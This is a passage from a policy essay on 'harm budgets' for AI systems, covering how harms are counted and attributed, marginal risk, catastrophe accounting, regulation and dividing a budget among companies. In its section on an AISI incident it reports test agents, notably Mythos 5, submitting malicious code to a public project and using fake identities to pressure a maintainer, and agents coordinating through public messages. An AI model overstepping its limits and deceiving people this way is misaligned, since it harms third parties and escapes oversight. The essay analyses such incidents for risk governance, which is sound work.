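Counting works well for harms that are frequent and individually small. The chatbot that causes two serious harms a day produces about 60 cases a month, enough to show whether the rate has doubled. The company can also deduct estimated harms in advance and correct the total after counting, which keeps the account roughly up to date even when reports arrive late. If it deducts two units a day, or 60 over 30 days, and reviewers later find 75 harms from that month, it deducts the missing 15 and raises the daily deduction to 2.5.

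A company cannot correct its charges for a catastrophe in this way. If a model helps someone kill 10,000 people, the first charge is 20 times a budget of 500 deaths, and suspending the service afterwards is too late to save them. The company would have to charge for expected harm from the first day. The forecasts of rare model behaviour described earlier could help estimate the chance that the model gives a dangerous answer, but not the chance that someone acts on it. As with nuclear reactors, years without a disaster would be weak evidence that the charge was right.

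Catastrophes also need a separate account. In a shared account, a company could offset a 0.01% chance of killing 10,000 people by preventing one fatal dosing error, because each counts as one expected death. But the company can check the dosing figure against records, while its estimate of the catastrophic risk is little more than guesswork.

### Distress and causation

A large count can be very weak evidence of what a model caused. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had 800 million users, so the news site The Decoder put the two groups at about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week. If the shares have not changed, the groups would be about 1.8 million and 840,000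 of the 1.2 billion users in September 2026.

These figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. As OpenAI points out, any large population includes people with such symptoms. A model that helped every one of them would produce the same count.

The count also depends on the detector. OpenAI says that because these conversations are so rare, it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. Suppose 0.05% of users are actually planning suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 0.145% of users, close to the published figure, and more than two-thirds of those would be false alarms. These error rates are invented, but small changes in them could change the total by hundreds of thousands of people.

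A harm budget would work better if it counted bad responses instead of distress. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of responses that fell short of its guidelines on suicide and self-harm by 65%, and such a budget would reflect that improvement. But clinicians who rated responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the company and its critics could disagree over about a quarter of the responses counted.

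A bad response doesn't always lead to harm, either. Epidemiologists handle this problem with the attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have happened without the exposure:

(r₁ − r₀) ÷ r₁,

where r₁ is the rate of harm among people with the exposure and r₀ is the rate among similar people without it. Suppose 12 in 100,000 people who get a bad response attempt suicide within a month, compared with 10 in 100,000 similar people who get a good one. The fraction is 2 ÷ 12, or one-sixth. Six attempts after bad responses would then use up one unit of the budget, although nobody could tell which of the six the model had caused.

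Measuring that difference would be hard. A study with an 80% chance of detecting it, at the usual standard of statistical significance, would need about 4.3 million people in each group. That is more than twice the estimated number of users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week. The company could create comparable groups by releasing a safer version to a random half of its users first, but it would still need to learn of suicide attempts that happen offline.

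### What would have happened anyway

A company might also object that a scammer who used its model would otherwise have used something else. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as the tools already available. If criminals could have carried out 80 of 100 frauds just as easily with older tools, a budget based on marginal risk would count only the other 20. This is the right figure for deciding whether one release makes the world more dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed both its absolute and its marginal risk, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report.

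When a model's risk is measured against that of models already on the market, each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose the yearly chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 1%, and companies may release any model that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points. Ten releases that each add 0.15 points would all pass, and the chance would rise to 2.5% without any single decision revealing the total increase.

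A careless competitor can also move the baseline. In the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. One condition was that the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This is sensible, but checking it requires an estimate of total risk.

Marginal charges can even be zero. Suppose scammers could use either of two models to commit the same 100 frauds. If one company withdrew its model, the scammers would switch to the other, so each model has a marginal charge of zero, although the two together account for 100 frauds. One solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each model adds over every possible order of release. The first model released adds 100 frauds and the second adds none, so each company's charge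 is 50.

A fixed baseline, such as the tools available on the day the budget began, would prevent both problems. But it would become harder to use over time, because after five years nobody could be confident what criminals would have done without the newer models. The American fisheries agency faced a related difficulty when it compared leatherback turtles' future with and without Hawaii's swordfish fleet. Extinction in 2110 instead of 2115 was a small marginal effect, even though the species was dying out.

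### An attack that failed

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an incident that is unusually hard to measure against a harm budget. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs in which AI agents tried to break into a simulated computer network. In 10 of those runs, agents also took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

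| What the rule counts | Charge |
|---|---|
| Realised harm | 0 |
| The whole episode as one incident | 1 |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions | 10 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 19 |

A budget for realised harm correctly records zero when no harm occurs, but this makes a lucky escape look the same as a safe system. AISI concluded that, in several cases, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

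A nuclear plant uses up its budget while equipment is broken, even if no accident follows. Under the same approach, the malicious submission would count against the budget as soon as the agent made it. Suppose maintainers approve one such submission in 20, and approved code would cause 200 serious harms on average. The submission would then use up 10 serious harms of the budget, whether or not the maintainer noticed the malicious code. A company would need evidence on how often maintainers miss malicious code before it could use such a figure.

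It is also unclear how much the test reveals about ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Faulty instructions sometimes led an agent to believe it could not finish the task within the rules, but in some runs an agent misbehaved even with correct instructions. When AISI later replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

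Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. Those rates would be a poor basis for estimating how much of a harm budget each run uses up, because the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files.

Counting the incident against the developer's deployment budget would give developers a reason to permit fewer tests like AISI's, which ran under conditions that ordinary customers never get. It would be better to use the result to raise the estimate of how much budget similar work uses in deployment. Companies face the same problem with their own staff, who may keep quiet about near misses if each report brings a release freeze closer. A company could deduct less for near misses that its staff report than for those that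 outsiders discover.

### Misuse and copied models

A harm budget limits total harm, including harm for which someone else is to blame. If a criminal uses a model to commit fraud, a court might hold the developer responsible for little or none of the damage, but the developer can still affect the total by filtering requests, banning accounts or restricting who may use the model. Ziosi and colleagues argue that risk assessments should cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, but they find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. If a type of misuse is missing from the list, a budget of expected harm counts it as causing none.

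Even for a misuse on the list, a company can deduct the wrong amount if a safeguard fails unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in one of Anthropic's classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous requests. After finding the gap, Anthropic judged the risk from known chemical and biological weapons to be higher than it had before. Suppose a company had deducted one unit a month on the assumption that its classifier worked, when the true figure was five. After eleven months it would have deducted 44 units too few. If the window had already closed, the company should deduct the 44 units from the next window's budget. Otherwise, a mistake found after a window closes would never count against any budget.

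Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to budget for. The developer cannot repair the copies, switch them off or count how often people use them. It can act on the budget only before release, so it should deduct all the harm it expects the copies ever to cause at that point. If that is 100 serious harms in the first year and half as many in each later year, as people move to newer models, the total is 100 + 50 + 25 + …, or 200. A model that runs only on the company's own computers might also cause 100 serious harms in its first year, but the company could then withdraw it.

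The estimate must also allow for people who remove the safeguards. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered hazardous data out of the training material. The filtering worked, but its effect might not survive fine-tuning (further training by someone who downloads the model). A developer that based its charge only on the model as released would be assuming that nobody undoes the filtering.

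### Lives saved

Suppose the chatbot causes 500 serious harms a year but prevents 2,000, for instance by persuading people with chest pain to call an ambulance. If the budget subtracts prevented harms from those caused, the company is 1,500 in credit and would still be in credit if the harms it caused tripled. If the budget counts only the harms caused, the company has to suspend the service after the 500th, and the suspension could do more damage than it prevents.

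*RADE* does not let benefits offset severe harms. Its formula adds up the value of a system's work and subtracts the losses from ordinary failures, but severe harms have separate limits that apply however much useful work the system does. The main argument for this rule is that the benefits usually go to people other than those harmed. For example, a user who takes a fatal dose on a chatbot's advice gains nothing when the chatbot helps another user get an ambulance.

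The case for offsets is stronger when the same people face both the risk and the benefit. Patients accept drugs with dangerous side effects for this reason, and users might reasonably accept a medical chatbot that was far more likely to save them than to hurt them. The argument does not apply to someone who has never used a model but is scammed with its help.

Offsets are also hard to verify, because a prevented death usually leaves no record, whereas a harmed person can complain. The company would be weighing its own estimates of lives saved against other people's documented injuries, and it would have an incentive to make those estimates generous.

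Some improvements need no offset because they already reduce the charges. If an update prevents 100 of the chatbot's own errors and introduces 10 new ones, the count falls by 90. Crediting the company with the 100 as well would count them twice. If a system pays a customer a $500 refund by mistake, the company loses $500 and the customer gains it, so *RADE* would charge only the net damage, such as the time people spend correcting the mistake.

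Harm from refusals also needs careful accounting. *RADE* points out that when a system declines to answer, the unfinished work passes to the user. A budget that counted wrong medical answers but ignored harmful refusals would give a company an incentive to refuse every medical question. Counting both would remove that incentive, although harm from a refusal is even harder to trace than harm from a wrong answer.

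### Totals that hide who is harmed

In the earlier example, 400 of the 500 serious harms fell on speakers of one language. If those speakers make up 5% of users, each of them faces 76 times the risk that other users face.

A low average failure rate can hide a much higher rate in one category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, the study of AI agents' tool calls mentioned earlier, proves that if the overall limit on failures is α and a category makes up a share p of all cases, the failure rate in that category can reach α ÷ p without breaking the limit. Fields that determine where an action goes, such as the recipient of a payment, made up about 12% of the fields in the researchers' tests. An overall limit of 1% could therefore permit a failure rate of about 8% in those fields. This is how the overall violation rate could be 2.9% even though the software let through every destination field that attackers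 had altered.

Giving dangerous fields more weight in the average did not solve the problem. The researchers tried four versions of a single threshold on six models, and each version exceeded a 1% limit for destination fields on at least one model. The highest rate was 21.2%. Separate limits for each type of field kept violations to 0.3% or less, but the agents then scored only 9% to 15% for useful work, compared with as much as 43% under a single threshold.

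Separate limits also require enough data on each category. Fields containing passwords and similar credentials were so rare that the researchers never had more than 22 examples for setting a threshold. The strictest limit they could support averaged 6.7% for the model with the most data and 63.6% for the model with the least. They therefore pooled rare, high-risk fields. A company that wanted a separate limit for a small language community would face the same shortage, and pooling that community's data with data from others could hide the difference the company was looking for.

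*RADE* would still require limits on severe harm to hold for every affected group, and for low-value requests as well as high-value ones. A company may give paying customers faster answers, but someone on a free account should not face a higher chance of a fatal mistake.

### Who keeps the account

All these rules leave room for judgement, and a company that loses money when its budget runs out has an incentive to judge in its own favour. *RADE* therefore recommends that operators not set their loss estimates and limits alone, and that they at least publish the figures and the reasoning behind them.

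A dispute over Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on a close estimate. The company monitors how much AI speeds up its own research. Faster research is not itself a harm, but Anthropic treats it as a warning sign because capabilities could advance faster than safety work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI.

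In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two "plausible". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

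METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Cotra notes that in a securities filing earlier that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

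Outside measurement did not remove the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, most of METR's team thought progress had roughly doubled by October, but a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. That range extends well above and below the threshold. An outside evaluator is still useful because it has less reason to round 1.97 down.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since given outside assessors regular access. The terms of recent reviews differ in ways that would matter for a harm budget. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under the older, stricter terms. METR had much wider access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The newest terms appear in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of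 embedded assessments* (2026).

| Assessment | What the assessors can see | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anything, including the whole review; it withheld nothing |
| METR on research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Non-public information; it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
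| Six METR staff with access to Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Access similar to an employee's | Narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | A scope agreed with each organisation | Confidential information; it can also request delays |

In the November assessment, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on it, but could not show them the evidence. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable for research methods but applies much less to a harm budget. A competitor who knew that a company had used 400 of its 500 units would learn almost nothing about how to build a better model.

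An industry-wide total would require comparable figures from every developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a start, a pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks.

Governments already require some incident reports. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. These include deaths, serious damage to health and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, whether the AI system caused them directly or indirectly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

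The California law mainly covers catastrophes, dangerous losses of control and models that deceive their own developers. A single fatal dosing error could therefore be reportable in Europe but generally not in California. The attack during AISI's test probably would not have met either definition, because AISI found no resulting harm and the model deceived a stranger rather than its developer. A regulator that relied on these reports alone to track a harm budget would count some of the worst outcomes, but few near misses and almost none of the smaller harms.

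## Setting the size of the budget and dividing it

Once a company knows what counts against a harm budget, someone has to set its size and decide who may use how much of it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, suggests that a company can treat its risk tolerance as a "budget" and "spend" it on the capabilities it develops. A company that focuses on coding, for example, might assign more of the budget to the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and less to other risks.

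### From a tolerance to a test score

Engineers cannot directly measure a tolerance such as "less than a 1% chance a year of $500 million in damage" before a release, so Campos and colleagues translate it into two indicators. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's test score. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work.

In their fictional example, a model reaches 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. The company must then protect the model against theft at security level 3 on a published scale, to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

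1. Experts describe, step by step, how a model could lead to the damage, for instance by helping criminals find a flaw in a company's software.
2. They estimate the probability of each step for models of different ability. They might ask which tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by 10 percentage points.
3. Those tasks become the test, and the company finds the score at which the risk would exceed the tolerance.
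4. The company works out how strong its safeguards must be to bring the risk back down.
5. If it cannot make them that strong, it stops development until it can.

Any two of the tolerance, the score and the safeguards determine the third. Suppose security level 3 keeps the yearly risk at 0.9% for a model that scores 60%. A new version scores 75%, and the risk rises to 1.5%. The company can strengthen its security, hold the new version back or admit that it tolerates 1.5%. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so in practice a company mostly has to limit capabilities. They also concede that nobody can yet link test scores to real damage with much confidence.

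The example is still closer to a threshold than to a harm budget. Ten separate losses of $400 million in one year would not break it, because none reaches $500 million. The proposed risk register, in which a company lists its dangers, records only the risk level of its riskiest model. A company with five models, each with an independent 0.8% chance of causing the damage, would enter 0.8%, although the chance that at least one model causes it is 3.9%. To run a budget, the company would have to combine the risks from all its models.

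### Copying another industry

Campos and colleagues think regulators should set the tolerance, as they do in aviation. The American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours works out to one every 114,155 years of continuous flight.

According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Many now accept the same yearly risk of death for an individual, one in a million. They agree much less about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. British limits for transporting dangerous substances allow a chance of one in a million, while Swiss limits for tunnels and fixed installations rule out even one in a billion.

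A limit copied from aviation is set per flight-hour, a unit that AI doesn't have. If one chatbot request counts as a flight-hour, the limit allows the chatbot in the earlier example, with 2 billion requests a day, to cause 730 catastrophes a year. If an hour of running the whole service counts instead, the limit allows one catastrophe every 114,155 years, a rate 83 million times lower.

### Weighing growth against extinction

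Cost-benefit analysis avoids borrowed units, but few regulators have used it systematically. Maritime regulators are an exception; they calculated aviation's benefit per death, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues object that revenue would leave out much of AI's value, such as basic scientific discoveries.

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied cost-benefit reasoning to the largest possible harm, human extinction. In the simpler of two models, society runs a powerful AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly chance of extinction. Another year is worth the risk as long as

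δ × v(c) ≤ g,

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the extra growth. For the United States, Jones values a year of life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at $40,000 a person, so v is about 6. With growth of 10% and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the loss is 6% and the gain is 10%, so society should run the AI. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop when v reaches 10.

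How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount of well-being whether the person is rich or poor. When γ is 2 or more, the gains shrink faster and well-being has an upper limit.

| Yearly extinction risk | γ | Years of AI use | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
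|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 1% | 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 1% | 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |
| 2% | 1, 2 or 3 | 0 | None | 0 |

In the last row, the expected loss is 12% a year from the start, more than the 10% gain.

In the second model, society takes the whole extinction risk at once, when it adopts the AI. With γ at 2, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% to raise growth from 2% to 10% a year. Even infinite consumption would justify only 7.1%, because well-being has a ceiling. But if AI also halved the death rate and so doubled life expectancy to 200 years, the acceptable risk at 10% growth would rise to 29%. Longer lives count in the same unit as lives lost, so the ceiling doesn't limit their value. Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% if AI does nothing for life expectancy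 and rises to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

The method can justify any figure from zero to 91%, so it cannot settle the size of a budget, and Jones does not claim that it can. He describes the yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2% as "completely made up". The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people think extinction is worse. The models are more useful for showing which disagreements matter. Two people who both expect 10% growth may be arguing about γ, or about whether AI will cure diseases, without realising it.

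Both models also leave out the option of making AI safer first. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the scenarios he considers, that justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations are given no weight. A budget that accepted a 4% risk because the benefits were large would therefore be too generous if affordable precautions could reduce the risk to 1%.

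### Asking the public

The people who bear the risk may not share an economist's assumptions. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a University of Queensland survey of 933 Australians, in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. Half would not accept even a 1% risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

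These answers are far more cautious than most of Jones's results. But the questions were hypothetical, respondents did not have to give anything up, and Noetel, who led the survey, uses the answers to argue for AI-specific regulation. People's behavior can suggest that they tolerate more risk. Some regulators have looked at the risks people already accept, for example by driving, and by that test more than a billion people have accepted AI. But users may not know the risk, and they cannot accept it on behalf of people who never use AI.

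"As safe as aviation" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to aviation's death rate or its total deaths. Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight, and total deaths at about 150 a year. If one chatbot request counts as a flight, the service in the example could cause about 24,000 deaths a year and still match aviation's rate, but only about 150 if the public means aviation's total. Survey researchers can settle which one the public means only by asking about the total directly.

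### Starting from present practice

A regulator could avoid all these questions by measuring the harm that AI causes now and requiring less each year. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an unsigned web guide that applies climate policy to AI, suggests that organisations cut their total by 10% annually. Companies would know that the first year's limit was achievable, and nobody would have to agree on an ideal level of risk.

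Present practice may already be far too dangerous to serve as a starting point. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 70%. Spread evenly, 62% is a risk of almost 4% a year. Cutting that yearly risk by a tenth every year would still leave a chance of about 30% by 2050. For catastrophes, the starting point would also have to be a forecast rather than a count of past harm.

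### How far the answers diverge

Suppose a serious harm means a death, and a regulator has to set next year's budget for the chatbot with 2 billion requests a day, 1.2 billion users and 730 deaths a year. For the cost-benefit row, assume each user gets $10 of value a year and a life is worth $10 million, the figure used in Jones's estimates.

| Method | Calculation | Deaths allowed in a year |
|---|---|---|
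| Copy aviation's limit, by hours of service | 8,760 hours ÷ 1 billion | 0.000009 |
| Ask the public, and use aviation's total | 150 a year | 150 |
| Start from present practice | 730 less 10% | 657 |
| Copy aviation's limit, by requests | 730 billion requests ÷ 1 billion | 730 |
| Weigh costs and benefits | $12 billion ÷ $10 million | 1,200 |
| Ask the public, and use aviation's rate | 730 billion requests ÷ 30 million | About 24,000 |

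The highest answer is nearly 3 billion times the lowest. Much of that gap comes from the choice of unit, since both extremes are meant to follow aviation. If the regulator rules out a single hour of service as the unit, because it ignores how many people use the chatbot, the answers still range from 150 to 24,000.

The cost-benefit figure is also the break-even point, where the service does as much harm as good, and few people would consider that a sensible target. If users valued the service at $100 a year instead of $10, the figure would rise to 12,000 deaths, though no one would be any safer.

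Calculation alone cannot set a harm budget, so it matters who chooses it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate decision-makers, and Campos and colleagues want them to act through a democratic process. Until regulators do so, companies set their own tolerance for harm, often without stating it, each time they decide their safeguards are good enough.

### What companies and laws require

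SaferAI also scored 12 companies' written safety policies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic scored highest with 34%, OpenAI scored 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The criteria come from SaferAI's own framework, and SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which came third. The scores measure written promises rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had scored.

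Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. OpenAI called a harm severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company gave the probability of such harm it would accept, and none of the 12 stated its tolerance as probability multiplied by severity or explained how it had chosen that tolerance. A company cannot calculate how much of its tolerance a model uses without a probability, so none of these policies set a cumulative limit.

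xAI published some numerical limits in 2025, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Its models were to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Both limits are rates measured in testing. If users sent a million restricted questions and the model behaved as it had in testing, it could give nearly 50,000 dangerous answers and stay within the limit.

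The European Union's Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further. According to the institute's summary, signatories must set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk they identify, justify those thresholds, and leave a margin for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. But each company chooses its own thresholds and applies each one to a single type of risk. That measure does not require a limit on total risk for the company or for the industry.

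California's frontier AI law requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The law also doesn't set a cumulative limit, and a company that promises less in its policy has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a report on an expert meeting at Oxford, points out that society bears the risk from all AI companies together, while most discussion concerns one company's procedures at a time. If twelve companies each kept to a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year would be about 11%.

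### Dividing the budget among harms

Anyone who sets a total must decide whether unused room for one harm can cover an excess of another. American rocket regulators used to prohibit this. They limited the expected casualties from a launch to 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. They then replaced the three limits with a single limit of 100 in a million. The total allowance rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but a launch with 50 in a million from debris and 10 each from gas and blast would have failed before and now passes.

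Pooling makes sense for rockets because debris, gas and blast threaten the same people in the same way. It works less well when one limit exists for its own reason. *CENTRY* gives the general form of the problem for the data, hardware and models within one AI system. If each has its own limit, the system can meet the total,

R₁ + R₂ + R₃ ≤ B₁ + B₂ + B₃,

while one component exceeds its share. With limits of 4, 3 and 3, risks of 7, 1 and 1 add up to 9, which is within the total of 10. The first component is 75% over its limit, and the others' unused shares hide it. A regulator who saw only the total would not know that anything was wrong.

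A total within budget can conceal a dangerous company among careful ones, or a dangerous model among a company's safer products. Checking each share as well as the total fixes this, but gives companies somewhat less flexibility because they can no longer use allowance left over elsewhere.

Risks can also interact, so separate estimates can add up to less than the true total. For example, a model that is good at hacking is more dangerous if the company's security is weak, but the teams estimating those two risks may both leave out the combination. *CENTRY* requires the overall budget to cover any such error, so a company should leave part of the budget unassigned.

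### Dividing it among companies

The best-known precedent for dividing a fixed total among rivals is the carbon budget used in climate policy, which is the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still emit before warming passes a chosen level. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* puts it at about 400 billion tonnes from 2023 for a limit of 1.5°C, although estimates vary with the required chance of staying within the limit. The budget does not renew, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

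Suppose a country has 4% of the world's people and produced 20% of past emissions. If shares are proportional to past emissions, this country gets 80 billion tonnes. If everyone receives an equal share, about 50 tonnes each, it gets 16 billion. The first rule rewards the countries that polluted most, and the second requires them to cut emissions very quickly. Under a compromise called contraction and convergence, countries start from their present shares and move towards equal ones over several decades.

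The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the dispute by not dividing the budget. Each country sets its own target and must strengthen it every five years. AI companies now set their own risk tolerances in much the same way, but there is no common total to compare them with.

To see what each rule would do to AI companies, suppose three of them share a yearly budget of 500 serious harms.

- A large company handles 1.4 billion requests a day and causes one harm per billion.
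- A careful company handles 500 million and causes half a harm per billion.
- A newcomer handles 100 million and causes four per billion.

Without a budget, the companies would cause about 748 harms a year. Suppose also that each company earns $1 of profit per 1,000 requests and stops when its share of the budget runs out.

| Rule | Large company | Careful company | Newcomer | Requests served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
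| No budget | 511 harms | 91 harms | 146 harms | 100% |
| Shares by past harm | 341, until day 244 | 61, until day 244 | 98, until day 244 | 67% |
| Shares by past requests | 350, until day 250 | 125, lasts all year | 25, until day 63 | 74% |
| Equal shares | 167, until day 119 | 167, lasts all year | 167, lasts all year | 53% |
| Auction | 409, until day 292 | 91, lasts all year | None | 81% |
| Common pool | Until day 244 | Until day 244 | Until day 244 | 67% |

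Dividing the budget by past harm is the closest match to the carbon rule and has the same flaw. The newcomer gets a larger share than the careful company because its record is worse, even though it serves only a fifth as many requests. If companies knew the rule in advance, they would also have a reason to delay safety improvements until after the regulator had measured their harm. Dividing the budget by past requests removes the reward for past harm, but it favours companies that are already large.

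Equal shares help new companies but leave nearly a hundred units unused while the largest service is closed for two-thirds of the year. They also depend on what counts as one company, so the large company could double its share by splitting in two. An equal share for each model would be even easier to exploit, since a company can release the same model under several names.

An auction gives the budget to the companies that earn the most from each unit. The careful company makes $2 million per harm, the large one $1 million and the newcomer $250,000, so the first two outbid the newcomer, and the public gets the most service for its 500 harms. The price settles at $1 million, the shadow price of a unit, and the government could use the proceeds to compensate victims. But an auction favours rich companies, and profit can be a poor measure of value. If the newcomer ran a medical service for people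 without doctors, its requests might be worth far more than it could charge.

Companies that receive free shares could also trade them. If every company received an equal share, the large company would buy everything the others did not need, and each company would end up using as much of the budget as it would after an auction. The newcomer could sell its 167 units for about $167 million, over four times the $36.5 million it would earn by running its chatbot. Equal, tradable shares would therefore attract companies that existed only to receive and sell them.

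Some climate proposals give poorer countries larger carbon budgets because they need to grow, and expect rich countries to cut emissions faster because they can afford it. *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* suggests that early-stage AI projects might similarly get larger budgets than companies with advanced safety teams. The analogy is weak here because a poor country's extra emissions help its own people, while a start-up's extra errors would mainly harm its users.

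### What a common pool does to competitors

A common pool has the advantage of needing no formula. In the example, though, the careful company causes 12% of the harm and has to stop on the same day as the others. If it spent money to halve its harm rate, the pool would last 16 days longer, but the company would pay the whole cost while its two competitors handled three-quarters of the extra requests. Like the swordfish boats in Hawaii, the companies would also have a reason to use the pool before their rivals did.

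A company could even gain from using up the budget. Suppose the budget covers only chatbots, and one of the three companies earns most of its money from another business. That company would lose less from a shutdown than the others would, so it could be careless at their expense.

Companies may behave as though they shared a pool even when no regulator has set one up. Koessler and colleagues warn that if each company counts its competitors' expected systems as part of the background risk, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The Anthropic policy that SaferAI scored had a clause similar to the OpenAI one described earlier. It allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because the extra risk "attributable to us would be small".

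Individual shares give each company the full benefit of its own improvements, but only if someone can measure its harm. Carbon accounting works fairly well because inspectors can calculate emissions from the fuel a plant burns. Even so, weak checks have let companies claim credit for reductions that never happened. Tradable shares would give AI companies another reason to understate their harm, because they could sell every unit they appeared not to use.

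### Dividing it among models and years

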